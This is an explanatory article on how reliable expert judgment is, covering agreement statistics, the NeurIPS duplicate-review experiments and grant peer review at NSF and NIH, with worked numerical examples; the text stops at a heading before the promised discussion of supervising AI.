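# How reliable is expert judgment? Peer review, grading, diagnosis and professional decisions, and what they imply for people supervising AI

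## What does it mean for an expert's judgment to be reliable, and how is it measured?

Expert judgment is the assessment of a case by a person with special training or experience, such as a radiologist reading a scan, an examiner marking an essay, a judge setting a sentence or a scientist refereeing a colleague's paper. Institutions rely on it where no instrument or rule gives the answer. For more than a century, researchers have tested it by giving the same case to several experts, or to one expert twice, and counting how often the answers match. Where later events show who was right, they compare the answers with those events. Psychologists, physicians, education researchers and lawyers have done this research largely separately, but with shared statistical methods. It now matters to developers of artificial intelligence too, because they train and test their systems on ratings by people.

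Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent judgments of the same case agree. Accuracy is how close a judgment comes to the truth, or to the later outcome where there is one. Five doctors who all miss the same hairline fracture agree perfectly but are wrong. If one doctor reports a fracture and another reports none, exactly one of them is wrong, even if we don't know which. Suppose two doctors disagree on 20 of 100 such yes-or-no questions. They have made at least 20 errors in 200 answers, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. It may be far lower, since they can also both be wrong on the 80 cases where they agree.

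Expert judgments can therefore be valid only if they are reliable, a rule that *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* repeats for research funding. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) quantifies this rule for selection procedures by using the agreement among raters to set a lower bound on the rate of false positives, meaning candidates who were selected but should not have been.

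Researchers check whether different experts agree on the same case (inter-rater agreement) and whether one expert, judging a case again, agrees with his or her earlier judgment (self-consistency). A lack of self-consistency is more troubling, because differences in training or school of thought can't explain it.

### Yes-or-no judgments: percentage agreement and kappa

The plainest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is luck. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give the example of two coins: flip both at once, and they will match about half the time. Jacob Cohen introduced a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa is the agreement that the raters achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

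kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Raters who match less often than chance would have them match get a negative value.

Suppose two raters judge 100 cases. They both say yes to 40, both say no to 40, and disagree on the other 20, with each rater saying yes to ten of those. They agree on 80% of cases. Each rater said yes to half the cases, so if both had answered at random at the same rate, they would have agreed on yes in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and on no in another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

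Now take 100 cases in which yes is rare. Both raters say yes to 5 and no to 75, and they again split on 20, ten each way. Agreement is still 80%. But each rater says yes to only 15 cases, so random answers at that rate would match on yes in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of cases and on no in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%. Chance agreement is 74.5%, and kappa drops to (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22.

This is because two people who nearly always answer no will seldom disagree, even if they answer without looking at the cases. Answering that way would produce 50 disagreements in 100 cases where yes and no are equally common, but only 25.5 where yes is rare. Twenty disagreements is far fewer than 50 but only slightly fewer than 25.5.

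Kowalska and colleagues' own data show the same thing. Two veterinary ophthalmologists examined the eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each was sound enough for breeding. They agreed on 88% of the left eyes, with a kappa of 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the figures so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

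| Cases | Both yes | Both no | Raters differ | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, yes common | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Invented, yes rare | 5 | 75 | 20 | 80% | 74.5% | 0.22 |
| Dogs' left eyes | 52 | 1 | 7 | 88% | 86% | 0.18 |
| Dogs' left eyes, rebalanced | 27 | 26 | 7 | 88% | 50% | 0.77 |
| Dogs' right eyes | 51 | 6 | 1 | 98% | 80% | 0.91 |

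"No" was also uncommon for the right eyes, yet kappa was 0.91 because the two examiners disagreed on only one eye. When one answer is rare, each disagreement lowers kappa more, but rarity alone does not make kappa low.

Kappa is therefore a poor measure for comparing raters' skill across studies. If two raters each get 90% of the true yes cases and 90% of the true no cases right, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of cases regardless of how many are true yeses. But their kappa will be 0.64 if half the cases are true yeses and 0.25 if one in twenty is, even though their accuracy on each kind of case is the same.

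Still, dismissing a low kappa as an artifact would be a mistake. In the invented example where yes is rare, when one rater says yes, the other agrees only 5 times out of 15. If yes means cancer, this matters most, and the 80% overall agreement hides it. Kowalska and colleagues therefore advise reporting agreement on each answer separately. For yes, this is twice the number of joint yeses, divided by that same number plus all the disagreements. In the rare example, it is 33% for yes and 88% for no. On the dogs' left eyes, it was 94% for "breed" and 22% for "do not breed". An alternative, prevalence-and-bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the observed agreement minus 1. It equals 0.60 in both invented examples, so it removes the effect of rarity but also the warning about the rare answer. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside kappa, not instead of it.

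*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even be negative when raters agree on nearly everything, if all their agreement falls on one answer. The adjectives often used to describe kappa values are conventions that vary between scales. The left-eye kappa of 0.18 is "slight" agreement on one widely used scale and "poor" on two others. Fleiss' kappa is used for more than two raters, and weighted kappa for graded categories, where a small disagreement should count less than a large one.

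### Scores on a scale: the intraclass correlation

Many experts give a score, such as 7 out of 9 or 62 out of 100. An ordinary correlation between two raters' scores is not enough to show that they agree. *Video feedback compared to treatment as usual in families* notes that if one rater always scores exactly 20 points above the other, the correlation is a perfect 1.0. A candidate's score would still differ by 20 points depending on which rater marked the work.

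The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates it with measurements, in degrees, of six imaginary patients' spinal movement. The patients' true values have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 9.6, and the measurement errors have a variance of 12.8. Reliability is therefore 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8) = 0.43, which means that 43% of the variance in the measurements comes from real differences between the patients.

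Real studies have no column of true values. Researchers work instead from how much the average scores of different cases vary, compared with how much the scores for the same case vary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, treat each reviewer's score for a grant proposal as the sum of an overall mean, an amount peculiar to the proposal, and a random error. Write τ² for the variance of the proposals' amounts and σ² for the variance of the errors. Then

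single-rater ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

and this equals the correlation one should expect between two reviewers of the same proposal. The term "real differences" needs a grain of salt. In practice τ² takes in whatever the judges have in common, mistakes included. If every reviewer overrates proposals from famous universities, the shared error raises the ICC.

Shrout and Fleiss set out six versions of the ICC in *Intraclass correlations* (1979), and later statisticians extended the list to ten. Two choices matter most to readers. The first is whether the ICC describes a single rater or the average of several, since the figure for an average is generally higher. The second is whether raters must give the same score (absolute agreement) or only keep the same distance from each other throughout (consistency). A rater who is always 20 points stricter than the others does not lower a consistency ICC.

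Like kappa, the ICC depends on the cases as well as the judges. If τ² and σ² are both 4, the ICC is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50. If removing the best and worst cases shrinks τ² to 1, the ICC falls to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20, even though the judges err just as much as before. This drop in measured reliability when the cases are all of similar quality is called range restriction.

Erosheva and colleagues measured this effect in scores for 2,076 applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Across all applications, the single-rater ICC was 0.34. When they kept only the best-rated applications, the estimate was exactly zero for every subset smaller than about the top 69%. Part of that drop occurred because they selected the best applications using the same scores they then analyzed, which reduces the differences between average scores more than selecting by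 an independent measure of quality would. They also warn that with two or three reviewers per proposal, the standard estimation method can return zero when the true value is above zero. But the formula still implies a lower ICC when applications differ less in quality, so the same effect will appear in studies of only funded proposals, published papers or admitted students.

A wide range of cases has the opposite effect, raising the ICC. Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, had nine health professionals rate 60 answers to questions about desk work, 20 each from a specialized chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot and standard printed materials. The single-rater ICC was 0.93 across all 60 answers but lower within the answers from any one source. The experts agreed more on which sources were better than on which answers from a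 given source were better.

### How many judges are enough?

If judges' errors are independent, they partly cancel in an average. With n judges the error variance falls from σ² to σ²/n while τ² stays put. The Spearman–Brown formula expresses the gain in terms of the single-rater ICC, here r:

ICC of the average of n raters = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 reviews of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found a single-rater ICC of 0.26. The fund obtained an average of 2.82 reviews per proposal, which brings the reliability of the mean score to about 0.50. Reaching 0.75 would take nine reviewers, since eight give 8 × 0.26 / (1 + 7 × 0.26) = 0.74 and nine give 2.34 / 3.08 = 0.76. Each added reviewer raises reliability by less than the one before, so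 reaching 0.90 would take 26.

The Spearman–Brown formula fits the data well. For raters who scored the quality of intelligence reports, *Better Together* gives an ICC of 0.50 for the average of two raters, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for fifteen. From the two-rater figure, the formula predicts 0.60 for three and 0.88 for fifteen. Averaging does not remove an error that all the judges share.

Low reliability also limits how well anything else can match the judges. In classical test theory, the correlation between one judge's scores and any outside measure cannot exceed the square root of the single-rater ICC, provided that the part of the scores peculiar to that judge is uncorrelated with the measure. For an ICC of 0.26, the maximum correlation is 0.51. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) concludes that when two reviewers agree poorly with each other, a researcher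 should not expect an AI system or citation counts to agree well with either.

### Bias and noise

Kappa and the ICC describe agreement. To connect disagreement with error, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein borrow an equation from statistics. Bias is error that runs in the same direction across cases or judges. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, picture two teams of shooters: one team's shots cluster below and to the left of the bullseye, and the other team's land all around it. With noise measured as a standard deviation,

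mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose two valuers price a painting at 104 and 116, and it later sells for 100. Their average is 110, so the bias is 10. Each valuation is 6 from that average, so the noise is 6. The squared errors are 16 and 256, and their mean is 136, which equals 10² + 6². If both valuers settled on 110, the noise would be zero and the mean squared error would fall to 100, although the more accurate valuer's error would rise from 4 to 10. If they instead removed the bias but not the noise, their figures would be 94 and 106 and the mean squared error would be 36.

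Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that he suspected noise was a larger source of error than bias in many situations. Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025), in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, come to a similar view from studies that separate which cues a person uses from how consistently they use them. In these studies, inconsistency typically limits the quality of judgments more than cognitive bias does. The equation does not show whether bias or noise is larger in a given profession. It also treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad, which is a doubtful assumption when one leads to an unneeded biopsy and the other to a missed tumor.

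Researchers can measure noise, the scatter among judgments of the same case, without knowing the right answer. In a noise audit, an organization gives the same realistic case to many employees who do the same job and looks at how much their judgments differ. Executives at one insurer expected differences of about 10% between underwriters, but the audit found about 55%.

Noise itself includes level noise, which arises because some judges are harsher overall than others, and pattern noise, which arises because judges respond differently to particular kinds of case. Suppose Judge A gives nine years for a robbery and three for a fraud, while Judge B, with the same files, gives five and three. Judge A averages six years and Judge B four, so each is one year from their common average of five. If they differed only in level, A would be two years harsher in both cases. Instead, the gap is four years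 for the robbery and zero for the fraud, because A is especially stern about robbery. The squares add up as before. The variance between the judges is 4 for the robbery and 0 for the fraud, which averages 2, the sum of 1² for level noise and 1² for pattern noise.

If Judge A reads the robbery file again a year later, doesn't recognize it, and gives seven years instead of the earlier nine, the difference is occasion noise, which means that the same judge decides the same case differently at different times. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, count occasion noise as part of pattern noise. With judgments from only one sitting, a judge's settled severity toward robbers can't be distinguished from the effect of a bad morning. Sibony and Sunstein hold that pattern noise is often the largest component. It is also the component that each judge's average severity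 does not reveal.

### Four kinds of study

Researchers test expert judgment in four main ways. They can give the same case to several judges, which measures inter-rater agreement and, with enough cases, separates level noise from pattern noise. They can give one judge the same case twice, far enough apart or disguised well enough that the judge doesn't recognize it, which measures self-consistency and so isolates occasion noise. Where an office assigns cases to judges at random, as some courts do, they can compare the judges' average decisions. Each judge sees different cases, but large random batches should be alike, so a lasting gap between averages shows level noise in decisions with real stakes. This comparison doesn't detect much pattern noise. Finally, they can compare judgments with outcomes, which is the only one of these methods that tests accuracy directly.

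That last comparison needs a reference standard, the answer a study treats as correct, and good ones are scarce. A biopsy can show what a shadow on a scan was, but Erosheva and colleagues point out that grant proposals have no accepted standard. Some researchers have used later publications and citations instead, and others object that these don't measure novelty or rigor.

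## Would a second set of reviewers accept the same scientific papers?

Scientific journals and conferences decide what to publish by peer review. Two to four researchers from the same field typically read each submission and recommend accepting or rejecting it, and an editor or committee then decides. A submission normally gets only one decision, but the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have twice sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees and compared their decisions.

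### The NeurIPS experiments

In 2014 the conference's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of its 1,678 submissions at random. They divided the reviewers randomly into two groups. They split the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews of each paper, partly by hand, so that both groups had experts in every subject. Each group then reviewed all 170 papers independently. Four papers dropped out along the way. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the other 166:

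| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers (25.9%) and agreed on the other 74.1%. Committee 1 accepted 25.9% of the papers and Committee 2 accepted 26.5%. At those rates, two committees choosing at random would agree on 61.3% of papers, so kappa is (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or about 0.33.

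Most of the papers the two committees agreed on were ones they both rejected. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted. Rerunning the conference with the other committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers, while choosing at random would have replaced about three quarters. The sample is small, and Lawrence's *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* puts the share of accepted papers that would be accepted again at between 38% and 64%. It also notes that the area chairs, unlike the reviewers, knew which papers were duplicates.

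The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment with five times as many papers and didn't tell the committees about it. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions would have produced 35.1% disagreement, which gives a kappa of about 0.35. Rerunning the review would have replaced 50.6% of the accepted papers. Decisions were about as consistent as in 2014, although annual submissions had grown more than fivefold.

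The drop in disagreement from 25.9% to 23.0% is probably not an improvement. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreement. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out and gets a disagreement rate of 26.6%. But some authors may have inflated the disagreement by replying only to the committee that had given their paper the higher scores. The chairs describe 50 such papers in an earlier account, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*.

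### Where the disagreement comes from

Cortes and Lawrence divided the variance of the 2014 NeurIPS scores into three parts: 1.28 was shared by reviewers of the same paper, 0.24 came from differences in reviewers' overall harshness (level noise), and 1.27 came from each reviewer's particular reaction to the paper. NeurIPS already adjusted scores for harshness, but that removes only the 0.24, and about half of the remaining variance is still particular to the individual reviewer.

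Even that estimate looks too high. If half of the variance were shared, the single-rater ICC would be 0.50, and by the Spearman–Brown formula the average scores of two committees of three should correlate at 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies a single-rater ICC of about 0.29. Huang finds a similar gap in later data and suggests, plausibly, that reviewers on the same committee read each other's comments and move their scores closer together. If so, some of the agreement within a committee would not extend to a second committee.

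Reviewers also notice different things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split the reviews of 298 of the duplicated 2021 papers into separate claims. The reviewers of an average paper raised 27 distinct issues between them, about five each, and 81% of the issues were raised by only one reviewer each. Even counting loose matches, only 34% of one committee's claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews. Two committees can therefore reach opposite verdicts without contradicting each other on any point.

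### Why greater selectivity makes the list more arbitrary

Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated what share of the accepted papers would have changed in a rerun if NeurIPS had been stricter or more lenient. In their strictest version, only the papers that the committees chose for talks (orals and spotlights) count as accepted. Most papers that NeurIPS accepts get only a poster.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Share a rerun would replace | Share if committees chose at random |
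|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Actual list minus borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual list | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Actual list plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

A selective conference rejects far more papers than it accepts, so even a small share of one committee's rejected papers can make up a large part of what a second committee accepts. In 2014, Committee 1 rejected 123 papers. Committee 2 accepted 22 of these, or 18%, and those 22 were half of all the papers it accepted.

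This happens even if the reviewers judge just as well at every level. Suppose two committees' scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.55, as they did in 2014. On a rerun, a conference that accepted half of its submissions would replace 31% of its list. One that accepted a quarter would replace 49%, almost exactly the observed figure, and one that accepted a tenth would replace 64%. The same calculation gives 77% for orals and spotlights, but the actual figure was 88.8%, more than ordinary noise would explain. That figure is based on very few papers, though, since the committees picked 29 and 25 and had three in common. They also chose talks partly for their interest to a broad audience, which may be harder to agree on than quality.

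Accepting more papers would not have helped much. Adding the borderline rejections lowers the share of accepted papers that a second committee would replace from 50.6% to 42.7%, but the share would fall by the same proportion if papers were chosen at random. Either way, the committees do 35% better than chance.

### Journals and other conferences

The broadest evidence on journals comes from *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), which pooled 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts from medicine, the natural and social sciences, economics and law. The mean ICC was 0.34 and the mean kappa 0.17. Both measure agreement between individual reviewers, so the lower kappa does not show that journals decide less consistently than NeurIPS committees. Averaging the ratings of three reviewers would raise the ICC from 0.34 to 0.61, slightly above the 0.55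 correlation between the NeurIPS committees.

The true figure for journals may be lower. Larger studies found less agreement, and when Bornmann and colleagues gave them more weight, the mean ICC fell to 0.23. Publication bias could explain the difference, because a small study needs high agreement to reach statistical significance, and researchers and editors prefer significant results. Bornmann and colleagues call studies that report high agreement less credible than those that report low agreement.

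Nobody has run a NeurIPS-style experiment at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, but ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores. Huang used 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 to estimate what such an experiment would show. He first used the spread of scores on each paper to separate differences between papers from differences between reviewers. He then modeled how scores relate to final decisions and simulated two new committees for every paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, depending on the year.

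Huang checked the method against the 26.6% from NeurIPS 2021. With three reviewers per committee, the simulation gave 24.0%, which is within the margin of error. With four, probably the usual number at NeurIPS that year, it gave 21.9%, which is too low. The simulated area chairs followed the scores mechanically, and adding some randomness to their decisions raised the figure to 25.7%. So the ICLR estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

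Reviewing at ICLR did not clearly become noisier as submissions grew about 24-fold over the nine years, although many researchers believe that growth has made conference reviewing noisier. With the committee size held at two, Huang's simulated disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. But authors increasingly withdrew papers with poor scores before a decision, and the remaining papers were harder to decide on. When Huang included the withdrawn papers, the rise shrank to 0.21 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of score variance that comes from the papers themselves also showed no clear trend.

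Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, measured agreement by comparing pairs of papers submitted to the same conference, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer's score placed paper A above paper B, another reviewer's score did the same 61.0% of the time, excluding ties. Chance would give 50%. The scores for A and B generally came from different people, so differences in how harshly they score lower the figure somewhat.

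This is the same level of agreement that Bornmann and colleagues found 16 years earlier. If scores follow a bell curve and the single-rater ICC is r, two reviewers will put two papers in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 61% for r = 0.34. Co-authors also disagree, though they know their papers far better than reviewers do. When the 2021 NeurIPS chairs asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, they disagreed on which of two was better about a third of the time.

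### Do reviewers choose the right papers?

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references, so agreement alone doesn't show that they chose well. This also applies to committees of AI reviewers, which *APRES* (2026) found to be more consistent than human ones.

To test the 2014 decisions, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citation counts seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers."

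That conclusion goes further than the data support. The accepted papers' scores span a narrower range than the rejected papers' scores, which alone would lower their correlation with citations. If scores predicted citations equally well across the whole range and followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is lower, but its margin of error reaches almost to 0.15. Even among the rejected papers, scores account for only about 5% of the variation in citation impact. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

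Citations are also a doubtful standard for judging reviewers' scores. Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations (a correlation of 0.25) better than their scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, and that researchers cite those papers more.

Planting errors in a manuscript gives a firmer standard, because the researchers know what there is to find. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* summarizes one such study, in which 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, received three reports of medical trials with nine major errors added. They found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 major errors, depending on the report, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another study, in which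 68% of reviewers of an invented manuscript failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

Journals don't rely on one reviewer. If three reviewers search independently and each finds 29% of the errors, together they will find up to 64%, or less if some errors are harder for everyone to see. A reviewer also needs to find only one fatal error to recommend rejection. Still, detection rates can be low for real flaws as well as artificial errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials.

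Reviewers also see errors that aren't there. Liu and colleagues had a language model compare the criticisms of 101 NeurIPS papers with the papers themselves, and the papers contradicted 18.2% of the concrete claims. Some of these criticisms may have been fair when they were made, because the comparison used the published versions and authors could have added the missing material after review. Claims that both committees made were correct no more often than claims that only one made. Area chairs were ten times as likely to repeat an issue in their decision notes if at least three reviewers had raised it as if only one had, but they were no more likely to repeat it if it was correct.

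The most famous test of peer review is older and much smaller. Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, each from a different journal. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months before. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers recognized a resubmission, which left nine articles to go through review. The journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws".

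Critics object that these journals rejected about 80% of everything they received, so eight rejections out of nine is unsurprising. A journal that rejected 80% of submissions by lot would reject at least eight of the nine 44% of the time. But this objection does not show that peer review is reliable, because it implies that articles the journals had already accepted did no better than average submissions. If each article had had a 50% chance of being accepted again, as at NeurIPS, eight or more rejections would have occurred only 2% of the time.

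A better objection is that Peters and Ceci changed the authors' names. Reviewers at these journals could see who had written a paper, so they may have trusted the original authors more than unknown ones at an obscure center, which would be bias rather than noise. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an experiment at the 2017 WSDM computer science conference that makes this plausible. Reviewers who could see the authors' names favored papers by famous authors and from prestigious institutions more than did reviewers of the same papers who couldn't. Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under the original names, so their result can't separate bias from noise. Prestige can't explain much of the disagreement at NeurIPS in 2021, where authors had to submit anonymously.

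### Is review noisy only near the threshold?

The NeurIPS rejections give only limited support to defenders of peer review, who often say that it reliably filters out weak work and that most of the noise concerns borderline papers, where either decision would be reasonable. A paper that one committee rejected had an 82.5% chance of rejection by the other in 2014 and an 85.1% chance in 2021. If the committees had chosen at random, those figures would have been about 75% and 77%.

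Under the assumptions of the bell-curve calculation that reproduced the 2014 turnover, a paper that reviewers in general would place in the bottom half of submissions has only about a 5% chance of getting in. So peer review keeps out most work that the field as a whole would consider weak. It can still let in work that is wrong, since a well-presented paper with a buried error can look strong to most reviewers. Editors can strengthen this filter by rejecting some papers before review. In simulations by Esarey, which *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites, this partly offset a strong role for chance.

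Borderline papers explain only part of the disagreement. The 2021 rate fell from 23% to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting splits in which an area chair had marked the decision as one that could go the other way. They also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. The responses covered 99 of the 203 split papers. Area chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of the responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and sided with the other committee in 7%. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

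Some of the disagreements were far from borderline. For 26 papers, one committee recommended a spotlight and the other rejected the paper. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

Even if chance affected only the decisions on borderline papers, it would affect many authors, because there is no natural gap between good and bad papers and the cutoff often falls where scores are most concentrated. At ICLR in 2021, 30% of accepted papers scored within a quarter of a point of the cutoff. Luck evens out over a long career, but it has had little chance to do so for a researcher who has submitted only a few papers. Cortes and Lawrence therefore warn against judging researchers, especially young ones, by how many papers they have published at top conferences.

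## How far do research grants depend on who reviews them?

Reviewers of a grant proposal have to forecast whether work that nobody has done yet will succeed and matter, while reviewers of a finished paper can check what its authors did. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), about three assigned reviewers score each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and a panel then discusses the stronger applications and gives them final scores. Funders can support only the top-ranked applications. At NIH and similar agencies, the cutoff typically falls between the top 10% and the top 20%, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025).

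### The 1981 re-review

Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon ran the classic test with recent proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 50 each in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, describes and criticizes their study. NSF had funded half of the proposals. The researchers sent each one to about four new reviewers, ranked the proposals in each field by average new score, and compared this ranking with the one from the original scores. They counted a "reversal" whenever a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other.

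A quarter of the proposals were reversals, compared with the half that two unrelated rankings would produce. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and its author, and about half on "the luck of the reviewer draw".

They used "luck" to mean which reviewers happened to get the proposal, not that reviewers scored at random. Jonathan Cole told Garfield that equally qualified reviewers disagreed "on rational grounds", such as how much priority a subject deserved (*Refereeing and Peer Review. Part 4*, 1993). Stephen Cole blamed the disagreement on a lack of consensus at the research frontier of every discipline, in a comment printed with Cicchetti's *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1993). Physicists in the study agreed with one another no more than social scientists did.

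Harnad objects that the count of reversals is only a more dramatic way to report a correlation. The old and new average scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, depending on the field. He is right, because if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.62 implies reversals for 29% of proposals, close to what the researchers found. He also points out that a changed ranking does not necessarily change the decision. NSF's program directors made the decisions, and they read the reviewers' comments as well as the scores.

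He proposes using more reviewers. A correlation of 0.62 between two groups of four implies an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.29 for a single reviewer. With eight reviewers in each group, the correlation between groups would rise to 0.77, but 22% of proposals would still be reversals, only about a quarter fewer than with four.

### Why reviewers of the best applications seem not to agree at all

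Later studies found similar agreement between individual reviewers. Erosheva and colleagues collected most of the figures below. The range for NSF comes from *Registered report protocol* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2025).

| Funder or review service | Proposals | Which proposals | Single-rater ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 150 | Half funded, half not | 0.17–0.37 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 72 | All | 0.37 |
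| NIH | 2,076 | Sample of all | 0.34 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | All | 0.26 |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | Top 78% | 0.15–0.17 |
| NIH (simulated review) | 25 | Funded only, about the top 18% | 0.00 |

The last row comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018). They recreated an NIH review with 43 reviewers and found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was internally consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Other researchers have cited their study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

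Erosheva and colleagues reply that a result near zero is what range restriction would produce. NIH had funded all 25 applications, some at once and others after revision, so the applications probably differed little in quality. An invented example with six applications shows the effect:

| Application | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
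| D | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| F | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The reviewers are two points apart on every application, which gives an error variance (σ²) of 2. Averaging two scores halves this, so error alone would give the averages a variance of 1. Across all six applications, the averages have a variance of 3.5. That leaves 2.5 for real differences between applications (τ²), so the ICC is 2.5 / (2.5 + 2) = 0.56. Among the best three, the averages have a variance of 1, which error alone would produce. Nothing is left for real differences, so the ICC is zero, even though the reviewers are still two points apart.

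So Pier and colleagues' result does not show that NIH reviewers score arbitrarily. But if a funder can afford only one of these six projects, its choice still depends on the reviewer, because Reviewer 1 would choose A and Reviewer 2 would choose B. When the cutoff falls among the strongest applications, agreement within that group is what matters to the applicants. Erosheva and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that NIH tells reviewers to score against the whole range of possible applications, and that reviewers might separate the best ones more finely if asked to do only that.

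Even when agreement is measured across the full range of applications, funding depends heavily on chance. Erosheva and colleagues put the reliability of three NIH reviewers' average score at 0.61 and call this good agreement. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* reports a correlation of 0.62 between the scores of two Swedish panels that assessed the same 26 fellowship applications in 1994, and Cole, Cole and Simon's figures were similar. If scores follow a bell curve and a funder supports the top 20% of applications, a correlation of 0.61 means that a second set of reviewers would replace about half of the funded projects. At a funding rate of 10%, they would replace about 60%. Random selection would replace 80% and 90%, respectively.

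These estimates use the scores that reviewers give before they meet. Meeting may not help much. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes simulated NIH panels in which discussion brought the members of each panel closer to agreement but did not bring different panels closer to each other.

### The Marie Curie exception

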